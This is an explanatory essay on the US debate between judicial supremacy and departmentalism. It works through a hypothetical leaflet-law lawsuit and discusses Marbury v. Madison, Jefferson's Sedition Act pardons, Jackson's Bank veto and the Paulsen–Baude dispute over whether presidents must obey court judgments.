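# Judicial supremacy and departmentalism: who decides what the United States Constitution requires

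## The two positions and the parts of a court ruling

Judicial supremacy and departmentalism are rival answers to who has the last word on what the United States Constitution requires. Under judicial supremacy, the Supreme Court's constitutional interpretations bind all other officials, including those who were not parties to the case. Under departmentalism, also known as coordinate construction, each branch of the federal government may interpret the Constitution independently when it exercises its own powers. Murphy, in *Judicial Supremacy*, lists other final interpreters that Americans have proposed: Congress, the president, the states and the people. In his account, the Civil War ended the states' claim, and a claim for the president seemed too much like royalty for anyone to press it seriously.

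Richard Fallon (2018) recounts in *Judicial Supremacy, Departmentalism, and the Rule of Law in a Populist Age* that Thomas Jefferson and James Madison both held departmentalist views. Judicial supremacy has since largely displaced those views, but the disagreement still matters in practice. Baude, Bray and Levy (2026) write in *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis* that the executive branch's compliance with court rulings is now hard to take for granted.

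### The text both sides read

The Constitution's first three articles set up three branches of government. Article I gives the legislative powers to Congress, Article II gives the executive power to a president, and Article III gives the judicial power to one Supreme Court and any lower courts Congress creates (*The Constitution of the United States*, National Archives transcription). Roughly, Congress makes federal law, the president carries it out, and the courts decide disputes about it.

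Article III limits when courts can decide constitutional questions. The judicial power extends only to listed kinds of "cases" and "controversies", meaning live disputes between identifiable opponents. The list includes cases "arising under this Constitution", so judges can decide constitutional questions, but only to resolve such a dispute. A citizen cannot get a ruling on a law just because she thinks it is unconstitutional. She must show an injury, trace it to the person she is suing, and ask for something that a court can order.

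The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI, makes three things "the supreme Law of the Land": the Constitution, federal laws made in pursuance of it, and treaties. It requires state judges to follow them over any contrary state law. The list does not include court decisions, but the Supreme Court declared in *Cooper v. Aaron* (1958) that its reading of the Fourteenth Amendment was also supreme law. Both sides also cite the clauses that require officials to swear an oath to the Constitution.

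No clause of the Constitution names a final interpreter. Judicial review, a court's power to refuse to apply a law or official act that it finds unconstitutional, is also "nowhere expressly conveyed", according to the annotated Constitution in Justia's *Judicial Review*. The Supreme Court asserted this power in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), and Johnsen (2004), in *Functional Departmentalism and Nonjudicial Interpretation*, calls it integral to the constitutional system today. In her account, the open question is what part Congress and the president should play in working out constitutional meaning.

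### One lawsuit, taken apart

Suppose Congress passes a law that bans handing out leaflets in national parks, with a fine of $500 for each offence. Ana Ruiz, who hands out leaflets in a park in Virginia, believes the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She sues the director of the National Park Service in a federal trial court, called a district court. Ben Cole, who hands out leaflets in a park in Oregon, believes the same but does not sue.

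Ruiz and the director are the *parties*. Cole is not one, and the dispute between supremacists and departmentalists is almost entirely about how a ruling applies to people who are not parties.

The judge decides for Ruiz. The court's order deciding a case between named parties is called the *judgment*. It settles what the director owes Ruiz, even if the judge has misread the Constitution. As Baude (2008) explains in *The Judgment Power*, a final judgment bars other branches from correcting legal errors that they could otherwise correct. The loser may appeal, but may not ignore the judgment on the ground that the law was really on his side. But the article also stresses that a court has no power to tell people who are not before it what to do.

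With its judgment, the court issues an *injunction*, an order that requires a party to do something or, more often, to stop doing it. Here it requires the director to stop fining Ruiz. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, an injunction binds the following people if they have actual notice of it: the parties, their officers, agents, employees and attorneys, and anyone else in "active concert or participation" with them. Park rangers in Virginia therefore have to obey the order, but it does not bind park visitors who chase Ruiz away on their own initiative. In a 1945 opinion reproduced by OpenJurist, the Supreme Court held that an injunction may not make punishable the conduct of people who act independently and whose rights no court has adjudged.

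Courts sometimes exceed this limit. In November 2016 a federal court in Texas issued an injunction against the Labor Department over a new rule on overtime pay. When a worker named Alvarez sought pay under the rule, the Texas court held her and her lawyers in contempt. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed because Alvarez lacked the close legal relationship with the Department that would have bound her to the order, and the Department had not adequately represented her.

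The judge also writes an *opinion*, the court's written reasons for its judgment, which explains why the leaflet law violates the First Amendment. The opinion may persuade other people, but a trial judge's reasoning binds nobody in later cases.

That changes on *appeal*, when the losing party asks a higher court to review the decision. Suppose the director appeals to the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, and loses. The appeals court's decision becomes a *precedent*, a rule for later cases. District judges in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas must now apply it, as must later panels of the Fourth Circuit, but a judge in Oregon doesn't have to. If the Supreme Court then takes the case and Ruiz wins again, every court in the country that faces the question must follow its ruling. When the judges disagree, only the majority's opinion has this effect, according to the U.S.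 Courts' *Glossary of Legal Terms*.

Federal courts issue judgments about what particular people may do under statutes, not about the statutes themselves, as Walsh points out in *Judicial Departmentalism* (2017). The common phrase that a court "struck down" a law is therefore misleading. The leaflet law stays in the statute book after Ruiz's victory, and only Congress can repeal it.

Cole has no judgment and no injunction. If rangers in Oregon fine him, he can go to court, where the judge must apply the Supreme Court's precedent and rule for him. Whether the director may send the rangers to fine him in the first place depends on how a ruling binds. Walsh holds that a ruling can bind only as a judgment, as a remedy such as an injunction, or as a precedent within the judiciary. On that account, nothing has yet forbidden the director to fine Cole. Judicial supremacy adds that the Supreme Court's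 opinion is itself binding law for everyone from the day of decision, so the director may not fine him.

### Why judicial review does not settle the question

Judicial review is a rule about what judges do with the cases in front of them, while judicial supremacy is a rule about what everybody else does afterwards. The courts' power to hold laws unconstitutional therefore doesn't by itself establish that officials must stop enforcing those laws, so it doesn't answer the question about Cole. Murphy uses Jefferson as an example. Jefferson could concede that courts may refuse to enforce an unconstitutional statute and still deny that the other branches must follow the courts' reasoning. A judge who sets aside the leaflet law does not defer to Congress's view that the law is valid, and a departmentalist sees no reason why Congress or the president, with work of their own to do under the same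 Constitution, should defer to the judge's view.

The legal scholar Michael Rappaport, who leans towards judicial supremacy, grants that the Constitution's text alone does not establish it. In the second part of Law & Liberty's *Departmentalism versus Judicial Supremacy*, he reasons that a power over "cases" and "controversies" is a power to decide the dispute at hand, while a precedent concerns disputes that have not yet arisen. Any duty of the executive to follow precedents must therefore come from another source. He suggests the meaning of "the judicial Power" or the common law, the body of law that judges have built up through their decisions. Either argument would need evidence that early presidents and Congresses regularly followed precedents. He also suspects that such evidence might support a duty to follow only a series of decisions, not a single ruling.

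His argument creates a problem for departmentalists. If the limit to "cases" keeps a precedent from binding the president, it would seem to keep the precedent from binding the next judge too, yet most departmentalists accept that lower courts must follow the Supreme Court. They need another source for the judges' obligation, and a reason why it doesn't apply outside the courts.

Supremacists can also appeal to the order in which the branches act. Congress passes a law, the president signs it, and a court usually rules on it only after both have acted. If the president could then disregard the ruling and fine Ruiz anyway, judicial review would seem to have no point. Fallon notes that this difficulty partly flummoxed even Jefferson and Madison. It is a strong argument for obeying judgments, but a much weaker one for requiring the director to leave Cole alone, because a court can still protect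 Cole when he brings his own case.

### How far each view goes

Each label covers several positions, and writers who argue past one another have often picked different ones.

In its strongest form, supremacy covers everything the Supreme Court says about the Constitution's meaning. The law professors Larry Alexander and Frederick Schauer argue that officials should give the Court's interpretations "an authoritative status equivalent to the Constitution itself". On their view, officials may still criticise a decision, but they may not act against it. Fallon argues that if an interpretation really had the status of constitutional text, a president could not choose justices in the hope of overturning it, just as a president could not choose justices who had pledged to ignore the First Amendment. Yet presidents and senators of both parties consider how a nominee is likely to rule, and almost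 nobody thinks they should stop.

A more moderate supremacist asks officials to follow the Court's precedents in their dealings with everyone, so the director must leave Cole alone as well as Ruiz. The federal government endorsed this position in May 2025, while arguing before the Supreme Court against universal injunctions, orders that bar the government from applying a policy to anyone, including people who are not parties to the suit. Solicitor General John Sauer, the government's chief advocate there, told several justices that the administration would respect the Court's precedents nationwide, not just its judgments. Jack Goldsmith, in Executive Functions' *The Solicitor General Embraces Judicial Supremacy*, observes that the government never explained why precedents bind it, and that the government needed the concession to make its case. Without it, the government could have lost in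 the Supreme Court and kept applying an illegal policy to everyone who had not sued. Sauer said only that the government would "generally" respect the precedents of the lower appeals courts.

The most modest form of supremacy requires only finality, meaning that officials must treat a final judgment as settling the rights of the parties. Fallon doubts that American officials have always met even this standard. He describes a strong presumption of obedience that could be overcome in an extreme case, such as a Supreme Court order to invade Iran.

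In the first part of Law & Liberty's *Departmentalism versus Judicial Supremacy*, Rappaport separates departmentalism as to precedents from departmentalism as to judgments. In his example, a court orders the president to release a prisoner. A departmentalist as to precedents says that the president must release this prisoner but may follow his own reading of the Constitution in the next prisoner's case. A departmentalist as to judgments says that the president may keep this prisoner locked up. Rappaport regards the second view as an extreme minority position with very little basis in the original materials. The law professor Michael Stokes Paulsen, its most vigorous defender, argues that the president may refuse to carry out a judgment he believes to be wrong. Baude rejects that claim and would let the president refuse only if the court had no jurisdiction, meaning no legal authority to hear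 the case.

The milder departmentalism can still have large effects. In 2015 the Supreme Court was considering four Virginians' challenge to the Obama administration's health-insurance subsidies. Baude suggested in a newspaper article that if the administration lost, it could apply the ruling only to the four plaintiffs. National Review (2015) derided the idea as a "Get Out of Jail Free" card. The administration won, so it never had to decide whether to do this.

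The table applies these positions to the leaflet law after Ruiz has won in the Supreme Court.

| Position | Fining Ruiz again | Fining Cole, who never sued | Choosing a justice likely to overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supremacy for all the Court's reasoning | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, on the strictest reading |
| Supremacy for Supreme Court precedent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
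| Finality for judgments only | Forbidden | Allowed until Cole wins his own case | Allowed |
| Departmentalism as to judgments | Allowed if the president thinks the Court was wrong | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row fits both camps, because a supremacist who asks only that judgments be final and a departmentalist who accepts judgments as binding would give the director the same instructions. Most serious writers disagree over whether the director may fine Cole.

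### Where the two views agree and where they clash

Even committed supremacists leave presidents considerable discretion. Fallon observes that vetoes and pardons based on a president's own constitutional judgment draw little or no objection, even when the courts have disagreed with that judgment. If the Supreme Court had upheld the leaflet law, a president who still thought it unconstitutional could veto a similar bill, or pardon people convicted under the old law, without denying anyone a right that the Court had recognised. Fining Cole after the Court has ruled for Ruiz is different because it denies Cole such a right.

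Other acts are harder to classify. A president who declines to enforce a law that the Court has upheld violates no right that the Court has declared, but Article II requires him to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Congress might pass a new statute that rests on a reading the Court has rejected, and leave the courts to rule on it. Someone can consistently be a departmentalist about the veto and a supremacist about enforcement, so we have to weigh the arguments separately for each official act.

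Fallon discusses most of the main confrontations, and Baude (2015) supplies the dates of Lincoln's two speeches:

- 1798: the Kentucky Resolutions, on the states' claim to judge federal acts
- 1801: Jefferson's pardons under the Sedition Act
- 1803: *Marbury v. Madison* and *Stuart v. Laird*
- 1807: Jefferson's partial compliance with a subpoena in the trial of Aaron Burr
- 1832: Andrew Jackson's veto of the Bank of the United States
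- 26 June 1857 and 4 March 1861: Abraham Lincoln's speeches on *Dred Scott*, which had denied citizenship to Black Americans
- 1861: *Ex parte Merryman*, on military detention in Maryland
- 1937: Franklin Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court
- 1942: *Ex parte Quirin*, on the military trial of German saboteurs
- 1958: *Cooper v. Aaron*, on school desegregation in Little Rock
- 1974: *United States v. Nixon*, on the White House tapes
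- 1983: *INS v. Chadha*, on legislative vetoes
- 1997: *City of Boerne v. Flores*, on Congress's power to protect religious exercise
- 2025: *Trump v. CASA*, on universal injunctions

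## Using the veto and the pardon on the president's own reading

Courts have almost no role in vetoes and pardons. Under Article I, the president may sign a bill that both houses of Congress have passed or veto it by returning it with his objections. A vetoed bill becomes law only if two-thirds of each house vote for it again. Under Article II, he may pardon people for federal crimes, except in cases of impeachment. Neither article limits his reasons for using these powers. No court can order him to sign a bill or grant a pardon, or reverse a veto or a pardon because the court disagrees with his reading of the Constitution.

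This freedom supports a simple argument for independent interpretation. A president may veto the leaflet law because he thinks enforcing it would waste park rangers' time. It would be odd if a Supreme Court decision upholding a similar law prevented him from vetoing this one because he believes it violates the First Amendment. Early presidents treated unconstitutionality as the proper reason for a veto. Andrew Jackson's predecessors largely kept the veto for bills they thought unconstitutional, according to the editors' introduction to Jackson's *Veto Message Regarding the Bank of the United States*, and Jackson widened its use to bills he merely thought unwise.

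### What the Court decided in *Marbury*

Supremacists rely heavily on *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). The dispute began in February 1801, in the last weeks of John Adams's presidency, when Congress provided for new justices of the peace in the District of Columbia. Adams signed their commissions, the documents that certify an appointment, just before he left office. Annenberg Classroom's *The Rise of Judicial Review* recounts that John Marshall, then both secretary of state and chief justice, failed to have the commissions delivered, for reasons that remain unclear. James Madison, Thomas Jefferson's secretary of state, refused to hand them over. William Marbury, one of the justices left without a commission, asked the Supreme Court directly for a *mandamus*, an order requiring an official to perform a duty.

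In *Marbury v. Madison*, Marshall first asked whether Marbury had a right to the commission. He held that the appointment was complete once Adams had signed the commission and the secretary of state had sealed it. Because the office ran for five years and the president could not remove its holder, it now belonged to Marbury. Marshall considered delivery only a convenience, reasoning that if it were essential, an officer could lose his post because his commission was burned or stolen.

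Marshall then asked whether the law gave Marbury a remedy. Some executive acts, such as choosing whom to nominate, are left to the president's discretion. He answers for those only to the country and his own conscience, and no court may review them. But when a statute orders an official to do something specific on which a person's rights depend, such as putting a wounded veteran on the pension list, that person can go to court. Marshall put the delivery of a sealed commission in this category, so Marbury was entitled to a mandamus from some court.

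The remaining question was whether the Supreme Court could issue the order Marbury wanted. Section 13 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 authorised the Court to send such orders to people holding federal office. But Article III gives the Court *original jurisdiction*, the power to hear a case from the start, only when the case affects ambassadors, other public ministers or consuls, or when a state is a party. Other cases must reach it on appeal. Marbury's case fit none of these categories, and no lower court had heard it. Marshall concluded that Congress had tried in section 13 to enlarge the Court's original jurisdiction, which it had no power to do.

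Marshall therefore faced a conflict between a statute and the Constitution. He argued that a written constitution would limit nobody if an ordinary statute could override it, and that a judge must apply one and disregard the other when they conflict. In this passage he called it "the province and duty of the judicial department to say what the law is". The Court applied Article III, disregarded section 13 and denied Marbury's request. Because Jefferson and Madison had won, they had no order to obey or defy.

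### How much follows from "province and duty"

On a modest reading of *Marbury*, courts apply the Constitution in deciding their own cases, and their decisions settle only those cases. Marshall supported this reading when he wrote that people who apply a rule to particular cases have to interpret it, which is just as true of a president deciding whether to sign a bill. The statute he set aside was also addressed to the Court, and he declined to use a power that he thought Congress could not give it. He recalled a similar episode from 1792, when Congress told the circuit courts to report which disabled soldiers should receive pensions. The judges considered the task unconstitutional, and Congress replaced the law with a different system.

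The editors' introduction to *Marbury v. Madison* at Teaching American History points out that Marshall never claimed that only the courts may say what the law is. The site's introduction to Jackson's *Veto of the Bank Bill* goes further and classes Marshall as a departmentalist, alongside Jefferson, Madison and Jackson.

Supremacists, like the Supreme Court in *Cooper v. Aaron*, read the sentence to mean that judges interpret the Constitution and other officials follow their interpretation. Their best evidence from the founding period is *Federalist* 78, Alexander Hamilton's 1788 essay defending the proposed federal courts. Marshall largely repeated its argument. Hamilton called interpretation of the laws the "proper and peculiar province of the courts", and "peculiar" then commonly meant "exclusive". He also thought the courts should stand between the people and the legislature to keep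 the legislature within its limits. A supremacist can fairly ask why a president should judge his own powers if Congress can't be trusted to judge its own.

Hamilton's reasoning is narrower than his phrase suggests, though. Critics feared that courts with the power to void statutes would rank above the legislature, and he replied that the people rank above both. He also rejected the claim that Congress's reading of its own powers should be conclusive for the other departments, because no particular provision of the Constitution supported it. A departmentalist can likewise ask anyone who says that the Court's reading is conclusive to cite a provision that supports that claim.

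The modest reading of *Marbury* fits both what the Court did and the reasons Marshall gave, so supremacists need further arguments to extend the decision to other officials. Even with those arguments, they would have trouble extending it to the veto and the pardon, because Marshall held that the president's decision is conclusive where the Constitution leaves a matter to the president's discretion.

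### Jefferson frees the Sedition Act prisoners

The Sedition Act of 1798 made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government, Congress or the president. Officials arrested 25 members of Jefferson's party under it, and all ten cases that went to trial ended in conviction, according to an editorial note in the Adams papers on Jefferson's letter to Abigail Adams of 22 July 1804. The trial judges accepted the law as valid, and the full Supreme Court never ruled on it. The act expired the day before Jefferson took office in March 1801, but its expiry did not cancel the sentences or end the pending prosecutions.

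Jefferson pardoned everyone convicted under the Sedition Act, including James Callender, a pamphleteer who had libelled John Adams and to whom Jefferson had given money. Adams's wife, Abigail, reproached him. Jefferson answered that the money was charity and that he had released the prisoners without asking what they had done or whom they had offended. He considered the Act as void as a law ordering Americans to worship a golden image, and thought it his duty to stop its execution "in every stage". Treating every case alike is some evidence that he acted on principle, but it doesn't remove the suspicion of favouritism, because the people arrested were on his own political side.

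In her reply of 18 August, Abigail Adams presumed that the supreme judges decided whether a law was valid, and understood that only the power that makes a law can repeal it. She asked how a republic would differ from a despotism if a chief magistrate could annul a law by his own will. Jefferson answered in a second letter to her, of 11 September, that the Constitution gave the judges the power to pass sentence and gave him the power to remit it. The judges had a right to pass sentence because they believed the Act constitutional, and he had to remit the sentences because he believed it unconstitutional. He argued that if judges could decide such questions for the legislature and the executive as well as for themselves, they would become "a despotic branch".

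Abigail Adams's objection overstates what a pardon does. A pardon spares particular people from punishment but leaves the statute in force, and it covers only offences already committed. A president who pardoned everyone convicted under the leaflet law in 2026 would not make it legal to hand out leaflets in 2027. But Jefferson's account gives her some support. He discharged people who were still being prosecuted as well as those serving sentences, and the duty he described, to stop a law at every stage, sounds more like a refusal to enforce it than an act of mercy. The Act had already expired, so nobody had to settle whether he was pardoning offenders or refusing to enforce the law.

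Jefferson granted the pardons because he believed the Constitution denied Congress the power to punish slander, as supporters of the Kentucky and Virginia Resolutions had also argued. His reasons did not rest on a broad view of free speech. In the same letter he insisted that the states had the exclusive right to punish slander.

### His later defence of the theory

In his 1815 *Letter to William Torrance*, published by Teaching American History, Jefferson tried to say when a branch's own reading should prevail. He gave judges the final word on laws about property, character and crime, because they decide such matters "ultimately and without appeal". He thought the executive must likewise judge the validity of laws it administers with the same finality. He accepted that the branches might contradict each other and that this would be inconvenient.

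In 1819 Jefferson applied this test to his own presidency. Spencer Roane, a Virginia judge, had attacked the Supreme Court in newspaper essays under the name "Hampden". In *Thomas Jefferson to Spencer Roane*, Jefferson agreed with every word of the essays but went further. Roane had quoted the view that the judiciary is the last resort in relation to the other departments of the federal government. Jefferson replied that this would make the Constitution "a mere thing of wax" in the judges' hands. As examples of his own view in practice, he gave the sedition pardons, a treaty with Britain and Marbury's commission.

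Jefferson's refusal to ratify the treaty resembles a veto. The treaty did nothing to stop the British navy from forcing American sailors into service, so he rejected it without seeking the Senate's advice. In his reading, the Constitution required the Senate's consent to confirm a treaty but not to reject one. Marbury's commission is a much worse example. Jefferson held that a deed is incomplete until its maker delivers it, so he kept the commission, and Marbury lost a five-year office. With the pardons, Jefferson's reading had relieved citizens of a burden, but here he used it to deny a man something that the Court thought was legally his. Marshall had written that a commission isn't a deed and that, even if it were, handing it to the secretary of state would count as delivery. In Marshall's view, whether Marbury had acquired a right was a question for a court, so the executive's decision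 was not final.

Jefferson gave his fullest argument against judicial supremacy in an 1820 letter to William Jarvis, who had sent him a book that treated judges as the ultimate arbiters of constitutional questions. Jefferson warned that giving judges this role would put the country under "the despotism of an oligarchy". He wrote that judges are as honest as other men but no more so, and have the same passions for party and power. They also hold office for life, and he had already told Roane that impeachment was "not even a scarecrow" to them. Voters, however, can remove a president or a member of Congress who violates the Constitution. If the people lacked the judgment to use this control well, he thought the answer was to educate them.

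How well elections work as a remedy depends on who has been injured. They worked against the Sedition Act because voters replaced the party that had passed it, but only after printers had gone to prison. They work much less well when most voters do not mind if a small or unpopular group loses its rights. They also do little to restrain a president in his last weeks in office, when he can still issue pardons. Jefferson's argument is a good reason not to give judges exclusive control over every constitutional question, but it does not justify trusting a president with other people's rights, since presidents have the same human passions as judges.

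### Jackson vetoes the Bank

Jefferson's pardons contradicted trial courts, while Jackson's veto of the Bank of the United States at least seemed to contradict a unanimous Supreme Court decision.

Congress had chartered the Bank in 1816 for twenty years, and Maryland had taxed the Bank's branch in the state. In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), Marshall held that Congress could create a bank and that Maryland could not tax it. The Constitution doesn't mention banks, but it lets Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its listed powers, which include taxing, borrowing and supporting armies. Marshall read "necessary" loosely, letting Congress pursue a legitimate end by any appropriate means that the Constitution did not prohibit. He added that the legislature should judge how necessary a particular means was, and that the Court would "tread on legislative ground" if it inquired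 into this.

*McCulloch* also contains a line that defenders of judicial supremacy can cite. Marshall wrote that the dispute had to be settled peacefully and that "by this tribunal alone can the decision be made". But he was describing a lawsuit in which a state denied the force of a federal law and someone had to resolve the conflict, so it doesn't follow that a president must approve the next bank bill.

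In 1832 Congress passed a bill to extend the Bank's charter, four years before it was due to expire. Jackson received the bill on 4 July and vetoed it on 10 July. Much of his veto message concerns policy: the Bank's monopoly, its foreign stockholders and the profits it drew from the western states. He then turned to the claim that precedent and the Supreme Court had settled the Bank's constitutionality.

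Precedent should decide a question of constitutional power, he argued, only where the people and the states have clearly acquiesced. Congress had voted for a bank in 1791 and 1816 but against one in 1811 and 1815. In the states, he put the balance of official opinion at probably four to one against. As for the Court, its opinion "ought not to control the coordinate authorities of this Government", even if it covered everything in the bill. An officer who swears to support the Constitution swears to support it "as he understands it", not as others do. The House, the Senate and the president must therefore judge a bill's constitutionality when it comes before them, just as judges must when it comes before a court. (Officers' oaths raise wider problems than a veto does, since every official in the country takes one.)

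Jackson also made a more lawyerly argument that did not require him to disagree with the Court. *McCulloch* had left the degree of necessity to the legislature, and a president takes part in legislation when he signs or vetoes a bill. He reasoned that Congress and the president should therefore decide whether each feature of the new charter was necessary and proper. He concluded that many were not, including the government's pledge to charter no rival bank outside the District of Columbia while the charter lasted.

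This argument was enough to justify the veto. *McCulloch* held that Congress could create a bank, not that it had to. Vetoing the bill left that power intact and denied no one anything the Court had said they were owed. Jackson could have accepted Marshall's entire opinion and still vetoed the bill. He did not need the more sweeping passage about oaths and coordinate authorities, which was the one that alarmed his opponents.

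### Webster's reply

Daniel Webster, a senator from Massachusetts, answered on the Senate floor the next day. He had argued for the Bank in *McCulloch* and had close financial ties to it. But in *Reply to Jackson's Veto Message*, he conceded that each house may consider whether a proposed law is constitutional, and that the president "has the same right" when a bill reaches him.

Webster argued that a president could apply his own reading of the Constitution to a bill, but not to an enacted law. Once Congress had passed a law and a president had approved it, only the courts could decide whether it was valid, and no later president could disregard it because of his own scruples. Otherwise, Webster warned, statutes would become recommendations and court judgments mere opinions. Presidents would also have the *dispensing power* that English kings had claimed, a power to set aside laws they disliked.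 James II had asserted it shortly before he fled the country.

Webster thought Jackson had crossed this line because the message condemned features of the existing charter as well as the new bill. But Jackson was vetoing a proposal, which left the old charter in force, and he had limited his claim against the Court to Congress and the president "when acting in their legislative capacities". Webster had a better case against the message's reasoning than against the veto itself. An officer who swears to support the Constitution only as he understands it is bound by the same oath when he enforces a statute or receives a court order. Jackson had not explained why his principle should apply only to legislation, and a dispute over whether he would uphold a judgment arose the same year in *Worcester v. Georgia*.

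A fuller text of the speech, published as *Speech on the Bank Veto*, includes Webster's objection to Jackson's use of history. Webster said that many members who voted against the Bank in 1811 had no doubt that Congress could create it, so their votes were not precedents against its constitutionality. He asked what would ever settle a question if forty years of practice and a Supreme Court decision could not. He also objected that Jackson had made the Bank's validity depend on one man's opinion of which clauses in a charter were useful. Senator Henry Clay argued in his own speech on the veto that the framers could not have meant the veto to be used on a question that every department had examined so often.

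Jackson's opponents lacked the votes to override the veto, and he won re-election that autumn. The Bank lost its federal charter, but *McCulloch* survived, despite Webster's fear that nothing would stay settled. Later Congresses and presidents could still rely on the precedent when they chose. By the twentieth century lawyers widely accepted it as a basic reading of the Necessary and Proper Clause, according to the editors' introduction to *McCulloch v. Maryland* at Teaching American History.

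### Whether mistakes cost less in one direction

Supremacists tolerate these acts partly because they don't cause anyone to be fined or jailed under a law that the courts consider void. A veto on constitutional grounds usually leaves the government with less power than Congress wanted it to have, and a pardon on those grounds leaves fewer people in prison. If the president has misread the Constitution, the country goes without a law it could have had, or a guilty person escapes punishment.

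The argument treats constitutional limits as a series of separate checks, each of which can prevent a punishment. Before Ben Cole can be punished for his leaflets, the House, the Senate and the president must normally agree to the law, a prosecutor must bring a case, and a court must find the law valid. Even after a conviction, the president may pardon him. An official who thinks the law unconstitutional can refuse at his own stage, but he can't override another official's refusal. Hamilton defended the veto on similar grounds in *Federalist* 73, arguing that preventing bad laws would more than make up for the harm of losing a few good ones.

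A veto that limits federal power can also reduce liberty, since people sometimes need the federal government to protect them from someone else. In 1866 Andrew Johnson vetoed a civil rights bill for the formerly enslaved, partly because he thought it invaded the powers of the states. Congress overrode the veto, but had it stood, Black citizens in the South would have remained exposed to state laws that denied them the right to make contracts or own property on equal terms. A veto can also protect the president's own power. In 1973 Richard Nixon vetoed the War Powers Resolution, which was meant to restrain presidents from waging war without Congress, and called it unconstitutional. Congress overrode that veto too, but a president can sustain such a veto with the support of only one-third plus one of the members voting in either house.

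The argument for pardons also has exceptions, and Congress cannot override a pardon. Suppose the director of the Park Service defies the injunction protecting Ana Ruiz, and a court convicts him of criminal contempt. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Grossman* (1925) that the pardon power covers that offence. A president who pardoned the director because he thought the injunction misread the First Amendment would be reducing a punishment, as Jefferson did, but Ruiz would bear the harm if the president was wrong. The asymmetry argument is therefore strongest when the pardoned person's crime was resisting the government, and weakest when it was violating someone else's rights on the government's behalf.

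The argument does not extend to a president who declines to enforce a law. Such a president also seems to be using less power, and Jefferson's mass pardon came close to non-enforcement, but the table shows why the cases differ.

| Act | Cost if the president is wrong | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetoing a valid bill | The country goes without the law | Two-thirds of each house, or a later Congress and president |
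| Pardoning someone convicted under a valid law | A guilty person escapes punishment | Nobody |
| Declining to enforce a valid law | People whom the law protects lose its benefit | A later president, or a court if an injured person can sue |
| Enforcing a law that the Supreme Court has rejected | People suffer penalties the Court has held unconstitutional | A court, in each person's case |

A president vetoes a bill before it becomes law, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. A president who declines to enforce a law does so after both houses and a president have approved it, and Congress cannot override that refusal with a two-thirds vote. The Constitution also expressly grants the veto and the pardon but makes enforcement a duty. Declining to enforce a law often harms other people too, such as Marshall's wounded veteran, who would go unpaid. The argument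 from the veto and the pardon also does not help a president who wants to fine Cole after Ruiz's victory, because he would be adding a penalty rather than removing one.

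## Obeying or refusing a court's judgment

Ana Ruiz's injunction names the director of the National Park Service, so he has less freedom than a president deciding whether to sign a bill. If he thinks the judge misread the First Amendment, he can appeal, ask for a *stay* (a suspension of the order during the appeal), or ask the judge to change the order. An ordinary litigant would have to obey the injunction while seeking any of these. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of civil rights marchers in Birmingham, Alabama, who had defied an injunction instead of first challenging it in court. Four justices dissented because they thought the injunction was too plainly unconstitutional to require obedience, as Colorado Lawyer's *No One Is Above the Law* recounts.

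Most departmentalists would hold the director to the same rule. Paulsen would let the president tell him to go on fining Ruiz.

### Paulsen's case for refusing

Marshall reasoned in *Marbury* that a judge who finds a statute in conflict with the Constitution must follow the Constitution. Paulsen (2018) applies this reasoning to the president in *The President and the Myth of Judicial Supremacy*. He argues that a president must refuse to carry out an unconstitutional judgment, because the president has sworn his own oath and the courts do not outrank him.

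Paulsen then poses a dilemma for people who approve of Jefferson's pardons and Jackson's veto but insist that judgments bind the president. If judgments bind him, and courts decide how far their own judgments reach, a court could order him to follow its reading of the First Amendment in everything he does, and his independence would last only as long as the judges allowed it. But if the branches are equals, Paulsen sees no principled reason to make an exception for judgments.

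He illustrates this with an imaginary Sedition Act of 2017, a flagrantly unconstitutional law that the courts uphold in a case against Paulsen himself. Most departmentalists would let the president spare the next person charged. Paulsen asks why the president should have to execute him merely because his case came first. The example is easier than the cases that matter because the president could pardon both men. A pardon would not help a president who wants to keep fining Ruiz or to withhold money that a court has awarded someone. That president would need a power to override the court at the expense of the party who won.

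Paulsen admits that a bad president could abuse this power. He replies that judges abuse their power too, and that Congress can impeach a president who goes too far. But removing a president takes two-thirds of the Senate, so a president with 34 loyal senators could refuse one judgment after another.

For historical support, Paulsen cites Hamilton's remark in *Federalist* 78 that the courts "must ultimately depend upon the aid of the executive arm" to make their judgments effective. He reads this as recognising a check on the judges, though it is at least as natural to read it as describing their weakness. A landlord depends on his tenants to pay the rent, but that gives them no right to withhold it. Paulsen also concedes that he has found only one president who truly used the power, Lincoln in 1861.

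### The reply: a power to bind the parties

Baude answers that the exception for judgments comes from Article III. In his account, founding-era lawyers understood "the judicial Power" as a power to settle disputes conclusively between the parties. The president may interpret the Constitution when he uses his own powers, but those powers do not include deciding Ruiz's case.

Baude's strongest support comes from James Wilson, an early Supreme Court justice and a departmentalist on whom Paulsen also relies. Wilson taught that carrying out a judgment was "ministerial", meaning that the official had no discretion. A sheriff who received a court's order had to execute it, "not to dispute its validity". Opponents of the Constitution read it the same way. Brutus, a pseudonymous critic, complained in 1788 that nobody would be able to correct the judges' errors.

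Five Supreme Court justices were among the judges who objected to the 1792 pension law, partly because it let the secretary of war suspend their findings. Judges have an interest in saying that nobody may revise their work, so the executive's statements are better evidence of whether it must obey judgments. Jefferson's attorney general, Levi Lincoln, thought the Supreme Court had misread a treaty with France when it ordered the return of a captured schooner, the *Peggy*. He still advised that the decision was binding for that ship, but not for other ships.

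In 1808 a justice ordered a customs collector to enforce Jefferson's trade embargo according to the collector's own judgment rather than the president's instructions. Jefferson had his new attorney general publish an opinion that the court lacked jurisdiction to issue the order. Baude infers that Jefferson would not have needed this argument if he thought he could ignore any mistaken judgment. In 1809 President James Madison told Pennsylvania's governor that the president had no authority to block enforcement of a decree that the Supreme Court had sanctioned.

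Baude also uses this history to answer the dilemma. A judgment covers one dispute between particular parties, so a court cannot use it to impose its reading of the Constitution on everything the president does. Private law already worked this way. In 1809 Marshall thought that an old New Jersey treason judgment, which had cost a family its land, was probably wrong, but he held that it could not be disregarded until a court reversed it.

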